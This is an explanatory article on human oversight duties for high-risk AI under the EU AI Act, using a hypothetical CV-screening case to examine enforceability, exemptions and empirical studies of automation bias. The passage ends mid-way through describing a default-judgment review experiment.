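# Human oversight duties for high-risk AI and whether affected individuals can enforce them

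## What is a human oversight duty, and what does it mean to enforce one?

A human oversight duty legally requires an organisation that uses an AI system to put people in charge of monitoring it and stepping in when it goes wrong. Lawmakers impose such duties mainly for high-risk AI systems, which a law regulates strictly because of what they are used for, such as hiring, credit or policing. The most prominent duty is in Article 26 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which requires organisations to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Below, "the oversight duty" means this rule. Public authorities will supervise compliance and can punish breaches. The Act does not settle whether people harmed by poor oversight can also go to court, and neither do most comparable laws elsewhere.

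In a hypothetical but fairly ordinary case, a company receives several hundred applications for a job and uses software licensed from a vendor to score and rank the CVs against the job description. A recruiter opens the ranked list and confirms 400 rejections in one afternoon. Even if the recruiter does nothing else for four hours, that leaves 36 seconds per candidate, including the time spent clicking. One of the rejected candidates was well qualified, but the software misread her CV because of its unusual layout. A human rejected her without seriously reviewing her application.

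The AI Act assigns duties by role. Under the definitions that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* and Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* print alongside the legal text, the vendor is the provider because it developed the system and sells it under its own name. The company is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and not just for a personal, non-professional purpose. A company that builds its own ranking tool and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. The applicant is an affected person, someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of an AI system.

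If the company has assigned oversight to anyone, it is the recruiter, but Article 26 places the duty on the company. A recruiter who clicks through 400 names in an afternoon may be careless, or may have had no training and a target to meet. Either way, the company is responsible for how it set up the work.

### Why hiring counts as high-risk

A system can be high-risk under the Act because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including employment. The employment entry, quoted in the law firm Ropes & Gray's client note *Computer Says You're Hired, Fired, Promoted*, covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including software that targets job advertisements, sifts applications or assesses candidates. A tool that ranks CVs does what the entry describes, although the firm's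 general answer is that everyday HR tools are not high-risk.

The European Commission warns in *Employment*, its page of worked examples, that such AI systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. It adds in *AI Act*, its overview of the law, that people often cannot find out why a system produced a given result, which makes it hard to tell whether a hiring decision put someone at an unfair disadvantage.

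The company's software can be high-risk even if it only makes recommendations and a recruiter decides. Under the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and human involvement does not change that purpose. A provider therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category just by adding a requirement for human involvement. A narrow exception covers systems that perform a minor procedural or preparatory task, or improve work a human has already finished, provided they do not profile people. The Commission's examples include a tool that schedules interviews and one that only files the information from CVs in a searchable database.

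One of the worked examples on the employment page closely resembles the case of the 400 rejections. A tool scores and ranks candidates for recruiters who "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement algorithmic recommendations". The Commission still treats it as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input for the decision. In another example, about background checks, human review is formally part of the process, but the output heavily influences which applicants advance. The guidelines are a draft, and a court could read the Act differently, but the reasoning looks solid, because if a recruiter's signature took a system out of the high-risk category, hardly any hiring tools would remain in it, and the oversight duty would not apply in the situation the legislature wrote it for.

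### Oversight, review and compensation

The oversight duty is about organisation, meaning whom the company puts in charge of the software, what training they have had and whether they may overrule it. Breaching this duty is different from harming someone, though discussions of the "human in the loop" tend to confuse the two. A company that hands its recruitment software to an untrained intern is in breach before the first CV arrives, when nobody has been harmed. A company can also meet the duty and still harm someone, since a competent, well-supported recruiter will sometimes misjudge a candidate.

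A right to have a human decide or review one's own case is different, because it belongs to a particular person and covers only that person's case. The nearest equivalent in EU law is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts solely automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement. Suppose the company responds to a complaint by carefully rereading the applicant's CV. It has now reviewed her case properly, but the other 399 rejections stand, the recruiter is still untrained, and the company is still in breach of the oversight duty.

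Another remedy is compensation, which requires harm. *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) notes that the Act does not guarantee affected persons compensation, whereas the GDPR does, but only where the harm arises from the processing of personal data. That limit matters less for a rejected job applicant than it might elsewhere, because a CV consists almost entirely of personal data. However, the claim would be for a breach of data protection law, so bad oversight would be relevant only to the extent that it also breached the GDPR.

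### Public and private enforcement

Public enforcement means that authorities use orders and fines to make organisations comply. Under the AI Act, this is mostly the job of market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check compliance and can order corrections. Member states must lay down penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and may provide for warnings and non-monetary measures as well as fines. *Article 85* allows anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement, including the applicant, to complain to the authority. The authority takes the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but the applicant receives no part of any resulting fine.

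Private enforcement means that individuals or groups go to court themselves. To do so, they need a private right of action, a legal power to sue over the breach of a statute. Some statutes grant this right expressly. The GDPR, for example, lets people sue both companies that break the rules and regulators that fail to enforce them, as Tech Policy Press' *Europe Is Looking to Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* notes. If a statute doesn't expressly grant the right, a court may still find that it is implied.

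*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) observed that the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act created no legal right to sue a provider or a "user" (the draft's word for a deployer) and gave affected individuals no way to complain to the authorities. The legislature later added a way to complain, but no express right to sue over Article 26. Criticism has continued since then. *The European Union's AI Act*, a scholarly chapter on the law, faults it for leaving critical tasks largely to providers without adequate oversight or effective redress mechanisms.

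A statutory duty requires an organisation to do something, but whether the organisation owes that duty to a particular person is a separate question. A company can therefore break the law and injure someone by doing so, yet owe that person nothing under the law it broke. For example, a restaurant that fails to keep its refrigerator temperature records breaks hygiene rules, and the inspector can fine it. A diner who only reads about the fine has no claim, but one who fell ill may well have one, probably for negligence or breach of contract, with the missing records as evidence. The rule about records exists so that inspectors can do their job. Whether it also gives each diner an enforceable entitlement depends on what the legislature intended.

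Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code allows damages for breach of a protective statute. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, the Federal Court of Justice requires that the rule at least also serve to protect individuals against the violation of a specific legal interest. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) made a similar point about a neighbouring provision of the draft Act, which required providers to run a risk management system. It argued that in some member states, an injured person's claim for compensation would largely depend on whether that provision protects individuals.

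The oversight duty raises the same doubt, and the EU's own wording does not resolve it. The preamble to the 2026 amendment describes the Act's aim as the protection of "public interests as regards health safety and fundamental rights". A company's lawyer would emphasize "public interests", while the applicant's lawyer would answer that fundamental rights belong to individuals.

A legislature might want to leave enforcement to authorities because they can examine a company's whole system of oversight, while a court sees only the case before it. A rule as open-ended as "competent people with enough support" could also invite a lawsuit after every disappointing decision. But *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* described data protection enforcement, where people can complain and sue, as marked by "inaction and paralysis", and expected the AI Act to fare worse because affected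 people had no way to make a regulator act. The right to complain answers part of that objection, and the strength of what remains depends on how seriously authorities take the complaints.

### What an affected person might ask for

A claimant who clearly has the right to sue still has to ask the court for a particular remedy, and the possible remedies would do quite different things for the rejected applicant.

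An order to comply would make the company fix its oversight by training the recruiter, allowing more time, and giving someone the authority to overrule the ranking. This fits the oversight duty best because it makes the company do what Article 26 already requires. An authority can impose the order without a lawsuit, but it mostly benefits people who apply later.

The applicant would probably prefer to have a competent person read her CV and decide again. That person may also reject her, this time for good reasons, and the company may have filled the post by then.

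Annulment cancels the decision itself and is typically used in disputes with public bodies. If a welfare office refuses a benefit based on a risk score and a court annuls the refusal, the office has to decide the application again. A private employer's rejection letter has no comparable legal effect for a court to cancel, and cancelling it would not give the applicant an employment contract.

Damages compensate for a loss, so the applicant would have to show that she suffered one and that poor oversight caused it. This is difficult with one vacancy and 400 rejected candidates, because a careful recruiter might have moved her up the list and still hired somebody else. The AI Act gives market surveillance authorities no power to award damages, so she needs a court and a legal basis for her claim.

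### When the duty starts to apply

None of this can happen yet under Article 26, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, which include hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and in force from 27 July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

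The official reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's staff keep up to date, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, writes that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". She argues that the high-risk rules are too demanding for companies, so she would probably not want the extra time used to expose them to lawsuits.

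The amendment also exempts systems already on the market before the new start date from the Act's duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, which may matter more to people in the applicant's position. The legislature explains in the preamble that one lawfully marketed unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. So if the vendor first sold its ranking software in 2026 and doesn't change the design, a company could start using it in 2029 and apparently owe no oversight duty. Software rarely goes three years without updates, so much will depend on which updates count as significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

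As of December 2026, then, no company can have breached the oversight duty and no court can have ruled on a breach. Lawyers can only predict whether the applicant could sue over one, and they have to base that prediction on older judgments about other statutes.

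## What must an organisation that uses high-risk AI do to provide human oversight?

The AI Act splits human oversight duties between a system's provider and its deployer. Under Article 14, the provider must build a system that people can oversee. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign the overseers, follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and keep its logs. In the hiring example, the vendor decides what the recruiter sees on screen, and the company chooses the recruiter and how many CVs they are given in an afternoon, but neither article requires anyone to read a particular applicant's CV.

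### What the provider has to build

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the consolidated text, first requires that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them "effectively" for as long as they are in use. This is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both when customers use the system as intended and when they misuse it in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Confirming a whole ranked list of job applicants without opening a CV is arguably a very foreseeable misuse, so the vendor can't design only for recruiters who read the CVs.

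Oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a vendor could build a screen that shows the CV before the score, and tell customers to cap the number of candidates each recruiter handles per hour. According to the preamble to the EU law, the system should also, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it cannot override.

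Article 14(4) then lists what the overseer must be able to do. The vendor has to supply the ranking software in such a way that the recruiter can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies (a recruiter who knows that it garbles two-column CVs will open those first);
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which the Act stresses for systems that make recommendations;
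- interpret the output correctly, and not mistake a score of 62 for a 62 per cent chance of doing the job well;
- decide not to use the software in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar, which in hiring might mean holding back a batch of rejection emails.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the whole list, and the main verb is "enabled". The vendor must therefore make it possible for the recruiter to override a ranking, but this does not ensure that the recruiter ever will.

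A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, typically by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two members of staff must each confirm the match before anyone turns the visitor away. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so a legislature can exempt authorities that can detain or deport someone over a false match.

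The two-person check is also evidence that the legislature knew how to require a human check of each result, which helps in interpreting the rest of the Act. Article 26(10) similarly bars the police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the output of biometric identification from recorded footage. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 contains a comparable rule for hiring, credit or welfare.

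### What the deployer has to do

Article 26(1) of the AI Act, as published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use the software according to its instructions. Paragraph 2 requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define these four terms. In a recruitment department, competence presumably means being able to judge both candidates and the software's output, and authority means being free to overrule the software's ranking without first asking a manager. Support could mean anything from a contact at the vendor to enough time.

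Under paragraph 3, deployers remain free to organise their own resources and activities when they implement the oversight measures the provider indicates. How much freedom this leaves is open to dispute. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that providers must specify oversight measures but deployers need not implement them. On its reading, the general duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms, and the duty to monitor requires only passive observation, plus suspension when a risk appears.

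Suppose the vendor's instructions tell recruiters to open every CV before rejecting it and to handle at most 30 an hour. The 400 applications would then take more than 13 hours instead of four. On the interpretation that Gardhouse and colleagues propose, the company could ignore these instructions. But the wording of Article 26 seems to require the company to follow them. Paragraph 1 obliges it to follow the instructions and refers to paragraph 3, which protects its freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's measures. That presupposes that the company implements them. It could then choose which recruiters read the CVs and when, but it couldn't drop the reading. Still, no sentence in Article 26 plainly requires deployers to implement the provider's measures, and a company facing a fine would use that in its defence.

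Even on the stricter reading, the duty is only as demanding as the instructions. A vendor that sells its software as a way to save time has little commercial reason to require 13 hours of reading in its instructions. If the instructions only recommend "appropriate human review", the duty to follow them adds almost nothing to paragraph 2.

Paragraph 4 requires deployers to ensure that the input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Applicants write their own CVs, but the company writes the job description that the software scores them against, so the company is responsible if that description merely copies the profile of the last ten people it hired.

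Under paragraph 5, the company must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the vendor. If it has reason to think that even correct use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the vendor or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must tell the vendor immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules of financial services law. Police forces need not disclose sensitive operational data.

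Suspension is the strictest of these duties, because the text makes no exception for companies that would find it inconvenient to hire without the tool. But the duty depends on the company noticing a problem. If its recruiters never open rejected candidates' CVs, nobody learns that the software misreads two-column layouts, and the company has less reason to suspend it than a more careful competitor would. A company that does no monitoring at all is in breach, but how closely it must monitor depends on the tool's instructions.

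Finally, paragraph 6 requires deployers to keep the automatically generated logs that are under their control. They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the ranking software runs on the vendor's servers, the logs may be there too, and Article 19 places a similar duty on the vendor. Deployers must also tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, which matters mainly because of what those people can then do themselves.

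### Fixed and open wording

Some of these requirements are fairly clear, but others depend almost entirely on how a court or an authority interprets a word.

| Subject | What the text fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers | Human beings must do the overseeing | How much competence, training, authority and support is "necessary" |
| Instructions | The deployer must use the system as they prescribe | Which measures are "appropriate" to ensure this |
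| Risks | The deployer must report them and suspend use | When it has "reason to consider" that one exists |
| Logs | At least six months | Whether the system's purpose calls for longer |
| Remote biometric matches | Two people must confirm each one | When a legislature may consider this disproportionate |

Under the fixed parts, a company that had a second AI model check the ranking, with no person in charge, would breach Article 26(2) however accurate the second model was. But an inspector can confirm compliance with most of the fixed parts from the files alone, while the quality of the oversight depends on the open ones.

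The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Union law that postponed the high-risk rules, relaxed the general duty on AI literacy but left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now only have to take measures to support its development, and they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The better argument is that this softer standard does not extend to people who oversee high-risk systems, because the legislature kept the specific rule that they must have the competence and training the task requires.

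Lawyers also distinguish duties of conduct from duties of result. A doctor usually owes a patient careful treatment but not a cure, whereas a courier who guarantees delivery by Friday must deliver by then. Article 26(2) requires a result for staffing, since the overseers must actually have the necessary competence. A company that assigns an untrained intern therefore breaches the duty even if it sincerely believed the intern was competent. But nothing in the article requires the recruiter to catch every error, so a missed error is not in itself a breach. Under Article 14, too, oversight "shall aim to" prevent or minimise risks.

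### Complying while nobody looks

If the recruiter who confirmed the 400 rejections had no training and no power to overrule the software, the company is in breach on almost any reading. Suppose instead that the company chose an experienced recruiter, paid for the vendor's training course, which included a slide on automation bias, confirmed in writing that the recruiter may overrule any ranking, and named a contact at the vendor for technical questions. It also reviews the software's statistics every month and keeps the logs for a year. The recruiter still confirms 400 rejections in an afternoon because interviews start on Monday, so the applicant's CV gets no more attention than before.

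A lawyer trying to show a breach would probably start with the word "support". Time is surely part of the support a reviewer needs, and 36 seconds per candidate is very little. The lawyer would add that Article 14 refers to effective oversight, and that it would be odd to require the vendor to make this possible but let the company make it impossible through the workload.

The company would answer that Article 26 requires it to have people oversee the system, not review every output. A recruiter who follows the overall pattern and looks into anomalies is overseeing the system, even if he or she never opens most CVs. The company would also point to its freedom to organise its own resources, and to the two-person check as proof that the legislature spelled out case-by-case review where it wanted it. On the text alone, the company has the stronger argument. Its position weakens as review time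 shrinks, because at some point the recruiter could no longer notice anomalies and so would not be overseeing the system at all.

### Proving automation bias

If a company's overseers formally meet the requirements, an authority would have to show a fault in how they worked to prove a breach. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines whether an overseer's lack of awareness of automation bias could count as such a fault. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

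The provision addresses only the provider, which Laux and Ruschemeier see as a mismatch. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but other causes of automation bias, such as workload, training and the working environment, arise in the deployer's organisation. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 26(2) together with Article 14. They argue that because the legislature considered awareness of the bias important enough to mention, the "necessary" competence, training and support should include it, at least as far as the deployer controls the causes. They present this reading as plausible rather than settled law.

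Awareness is a state of mind, but it can in principle be proved, since criminal courts regularly have to establish intent. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the objection that a provider only has to enable awareness and is not responsible for what a recruiter actually thinks. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and that requirement would be meaningless if nobody had to assess whether the warnings had any effect. They conclude that if automation bias does occur, this could be evidence that the provider or deployer failed in its duty.

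Even well-trained people with enough time can rely too much on a machine, so over-reliance can occur when a company has complied fully. An instance of it may justify a closer look at how the company organised the work, but it can hardly prove a breach on its own.

Proving that the bias occurred is difficult too. A single decision will rarely be enough, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, because psychologists usually need many data points to establish a bias. Re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would probably cost too much and take too long. Standardised tests might help one day, but psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test for unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour.

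There may also be no agreed correct answer against which to judge the overseer's decision. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider treats a selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. The overseer may still judge the selection fair. The provider's threshold does not bind them, because the relevant standard is EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on such statistics.

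The rejected applicant's case is easier in this respect. If the software recorded her ten years of experience as none, that is a factual error, whereas the fairness of a shortlist is open to argument. A recruiter who compared her CV with the software's summary would have seen the error.

Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the only viable method of proof for now. An expert in behavioural psychology could examine what the company told its overseers about the bias and check the time stamps of their decisions for signs of inattention. In the hiring example, the logs might show 400 confirmations about 36 seconds apart and no departures from the ranking. This would suggest inattention, but the company could reply that the ranking needed no correction. To help settle the question, a second recruiter could read a sample of the same CVs without seeing the scores.

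Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a provider pressed to address this one bias could protect itself by designing the system so that overseers distrust it. Some applicants would then lose out because a recruiter overruled a correct assessment.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two broad ways an auditor can check whether oversight works before anything goes wrong. One is a checklist derived from Article 14. Sample items include whether someone has made the overseer aware of the tendency to trust AI too much, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button.

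Checklists are inexpensive and familiar from product safety. The company with the experienced recruiter would pass this checklist easily. A single slide could satisfy the first item, "adequate" is as open to interpretation as "necessary" in the Act, and a stop button doesn't guarantee that anyone would dare to press it. Adding more items would help only to a limited extent. Langer and colleagues note that auditors could add requirements indefinitely, such as for the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, and that it is unclear how often they should repeat the exercise.

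The other option is to test the oversight directly. Overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they detected faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the right decisions. Researchers could also compare designs, such as several ways of explaining a score, to see which helps most. Such tests measure what the Act is meant to achieve, but they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. The company might also have to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with experiments for cases where a checklist is inconclusive.

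The company could test the recruiter's oversight at little cost by slipping 20 strong CVs that it knows the software misreads into the next batch of 400 and counting how many the recruiter rescues. If the recruiter finds 18, the oversight is probably working for this kind of error, but if the recruiter finds only two, the training certificate is weak evidence of effective oversight. Article 26 does not clearly require such a test, and a cautious legal department might advise against it because the results could become evidence of failure.

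Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best available. Smaller companies, by contrast, may lack the staff to work out what the law expects and so may avoid useful systems altogether.

### Standards and official guidance

Harmonised standards could supply some of the missing detail, and providers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. DIN, Germany's national standards body, published the draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The public enquiry ran until 7 October.

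The draft standard's table of contents, also from DIN, lists separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, so the final standard may require more than a warning in the manual. Other clauses cover overload, the review of oversight assignments and measures for deployers to implement. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Judging by these names, a recruiter who checks a sample of rejections a month later would be doing retrospective review, which is consistent with the company's argument that oversight does not mean reading every CV.

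The draft will help deployers less than providers. It is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from BSI, the British standards body. It would affect a company that licenses ranking software mostly through the instructions the company receives.

Some national authorities have issued guidance for use until the harmonised standards are ready. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, published practical recommendations in its *Human oversight guideline* (2025) and planned to update it after the 2026 amendment.

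Article 96, as amended, also requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 26, with particular attention to small businesses and local public authorities. Legislators set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law, but none for those on Article 26. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the Commission only announced that guidance on the obligations of providers and deployers would follow. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, member states must take the guidelines into account when they lay down and implement penalties.

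### When the duties do not apply

These duties apply only if the system is high-risk. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026, adding a human reviewer does not change whether a system is high-risk. The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy.

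The law firm Freshfields points out that human involvement may still support an argument that a system has only a limited or preparatory function, which can bring it under the exceptions in Article 6(3). Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that the draft guidelines interpret these exceptions narrowly. A provider that relies on one must document its assessment and register the system.

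However, the provider makes that assessment itself, and no authority reviews it before the system goes on sale. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in how this works for one exception, which covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions and are not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Because of automation bias, a system can influence people even when it isn't meant to. If the provider misjudges this, the system counts as low-risk, and the rules meant to protect against automation bias don't apply.

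A company can also take on more duties than it expected if it uses a general-purpose AI tool to build an agent that sifts CVs. It then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, as Data Protection Report notes, and must meet Article 14 as well as Article 26. Agents are hard to fit into Article 14. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that its list of abilities presupposes behaviour that people can follow in real time and actions that they can halt or reverse. An agent that runs the whole recruitment process may have chosen its own screening tools and sent the rejections before anyone looks, and stopping it then would not undo them.

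Systems already on the market will probably be the largest group outside the duties. Article 111(2) exempts their "operators", a term that includes both providers and deployers, so the vendor is free from Article 14 and the company using the system is free from Article 26. Only the Act's outright prohibitions apply to them. The May 2026 draft guidelines give 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems, but the amendment has since replaced that date with the new start dates.

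The exemption ends when the design changes significantly, and the deployer's duties should then begin. The article applies the Act to all operators after such a change. The preamble to the amendment mentions only the provider's obligation to comply, but a preamble cannot override an article. The preamble also seems stricter than the article about which changes end the exemption, since it protects further units as long as the design "remains unchanged".

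For the ranking software, fixing the bug that garbles two-column CVs would hardly count as a significant change, while replacing the ranking model probably would. Retraining the model on newer hiring data falls in between. A vendor who wants to stay exempt has a reason to launch before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged. That could discourage useful improvements, because redesigning the review screen to make recruiters more attentive might bring the software under the Act.

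The exemption ends in any case on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, and at the end of that year for the AI components of the EU's large-scale IT systems, such as its border and visa databases. Because the August deadline depends on what the system is intended for, it is unclear whether it covers ordinary commercial products that public authorities use. If a city council uses the same ranking software as the company, and the vendor designed it for employers in general, the council could argue that the deadline doesn't apply.

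## How often do human overseers catch an AI system's mistakes?

How often human overseers catch an AI system's mistakes varies widely with the task. In one mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists got only about a fifth of cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. In another experiment, law students who could check an AI's claims against the original court papers corrected most of its mistakes. Researchers would find it hard to produce a comparable figure for hiring, because they rarely know which candidate an employer should have chosen.

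The relevant measure of oversight is the catch rate, the share of a system's mistakes that the overseer notices and corrects. Overall accuracy can be high even when the catch rate is low. If ranking software assesses 95 of 100 CVs correctly, a recruiter who confirms every result is also right 95% of the time but catches none of the five mistakes.

The AI Act's oversight rules only make sense if people can catch a fair number of errors. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that they mostly can't. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents on human oversight, including the draft AI Act, and compared them with the research on how people use algorithms. In that research, people followed wrong advice and rejected good advice. For instance, police in London judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often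 as they actually were.

Green's larger worry was that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable. A welfare office that would never let a faulty risk score cut off benefits automatically may adopt the score once a caseworker has to click "confirm", and can then blame the caseworker for wrongful refusals. Green did cite one contrary study, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

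### Experiments and field data from hiring

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were men whose CVs suggested they were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers matched these four for quality, while the fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants chose once without AI and then with simulated recommendations, some neutral and some skewed by race.

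Without AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the AI recommended only the white candidates for a high-status job, the probability that a participant picked more white than non-white candidates rose from 49% to 90%. When it recommended only the non-white candidates, the probability fell to 9%. When the AI's bias was milder, modelled on real systems, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations.

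This result is less damning than it looks because the participants had no individual mistake to catch. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the AI never meant choosing a worse one. The bias showed only in the pattern across lists, and each participant saw only a few. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, and not all were paying attention. In 15% of trials, they chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, and the researchers discarded those trials.

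The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested professionals instead. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task and played a game about repaying a loan. Human resources professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well at the arithmetic, and banking professionals earned more if the applicant had repaid more.

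About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and graded men and Germans higher. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

Professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model led to discrimination against women and Italians.

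Yet these professionals often overruled the model. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better, rather than automation bias. That may be right for individual decisions, but a small influence on each of many decisions still adds up. An auditor who saw how often the professionals overruled the model would probably have thought the oversight was working, even though it did not stop the discrimination.

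Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied recruiters at work, analysing 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Recruiters there search a CV database for people to contact about a vacancy. Software first offers them 100 suggestions, which they can use or skip.

Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women made each list by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity. In cases where recruiters looked at the suggestions, automatically contacting the top ones would have given a ratio of 0.71. The recruiters' own picks from the list had a ratio of 0.79, which closes a little over a quarter of the gap to parity. The ratio was 0.88 among the people they then found through their own searches, and 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the suggestions.

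The ratio also rose with scrutiny. It was lowest among the CVs that recruiters only saw in the results, higher among those they opened, and highest among the people they contacted. This suggests that careful reading helps, but recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, so the vacancies may have differed in other ways. Parity is also not necessarily the correct result, because the ratio covers all available CVs and not just those of equally qualified people.

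### Tasks with a right answer

Researchers can test oversight more cleanly in medicine because they can establish what a scan shows. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

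| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct, so nobody could tell from those cases alone which radiologists would notice an error. When the suggestions were incorrect, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases.

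Wrong advice did much less harm in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment that recorded participants' diagnoses before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Incorrect feedback lowered their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. Perhaps people who have already committed to an answer are harder to mislead. But the two studies also used different participants and images, so the comparison is only suggestive.

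The most encouraging result comes from American debt cases. If a creditor sues someone who never responds, the court can grant a default judgment without a trial after staff have checked the creditor's papers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the experiment ran without AI. In the other half, students saw an AI's verdict on each legal requirement and the passages in the case file that supported it.

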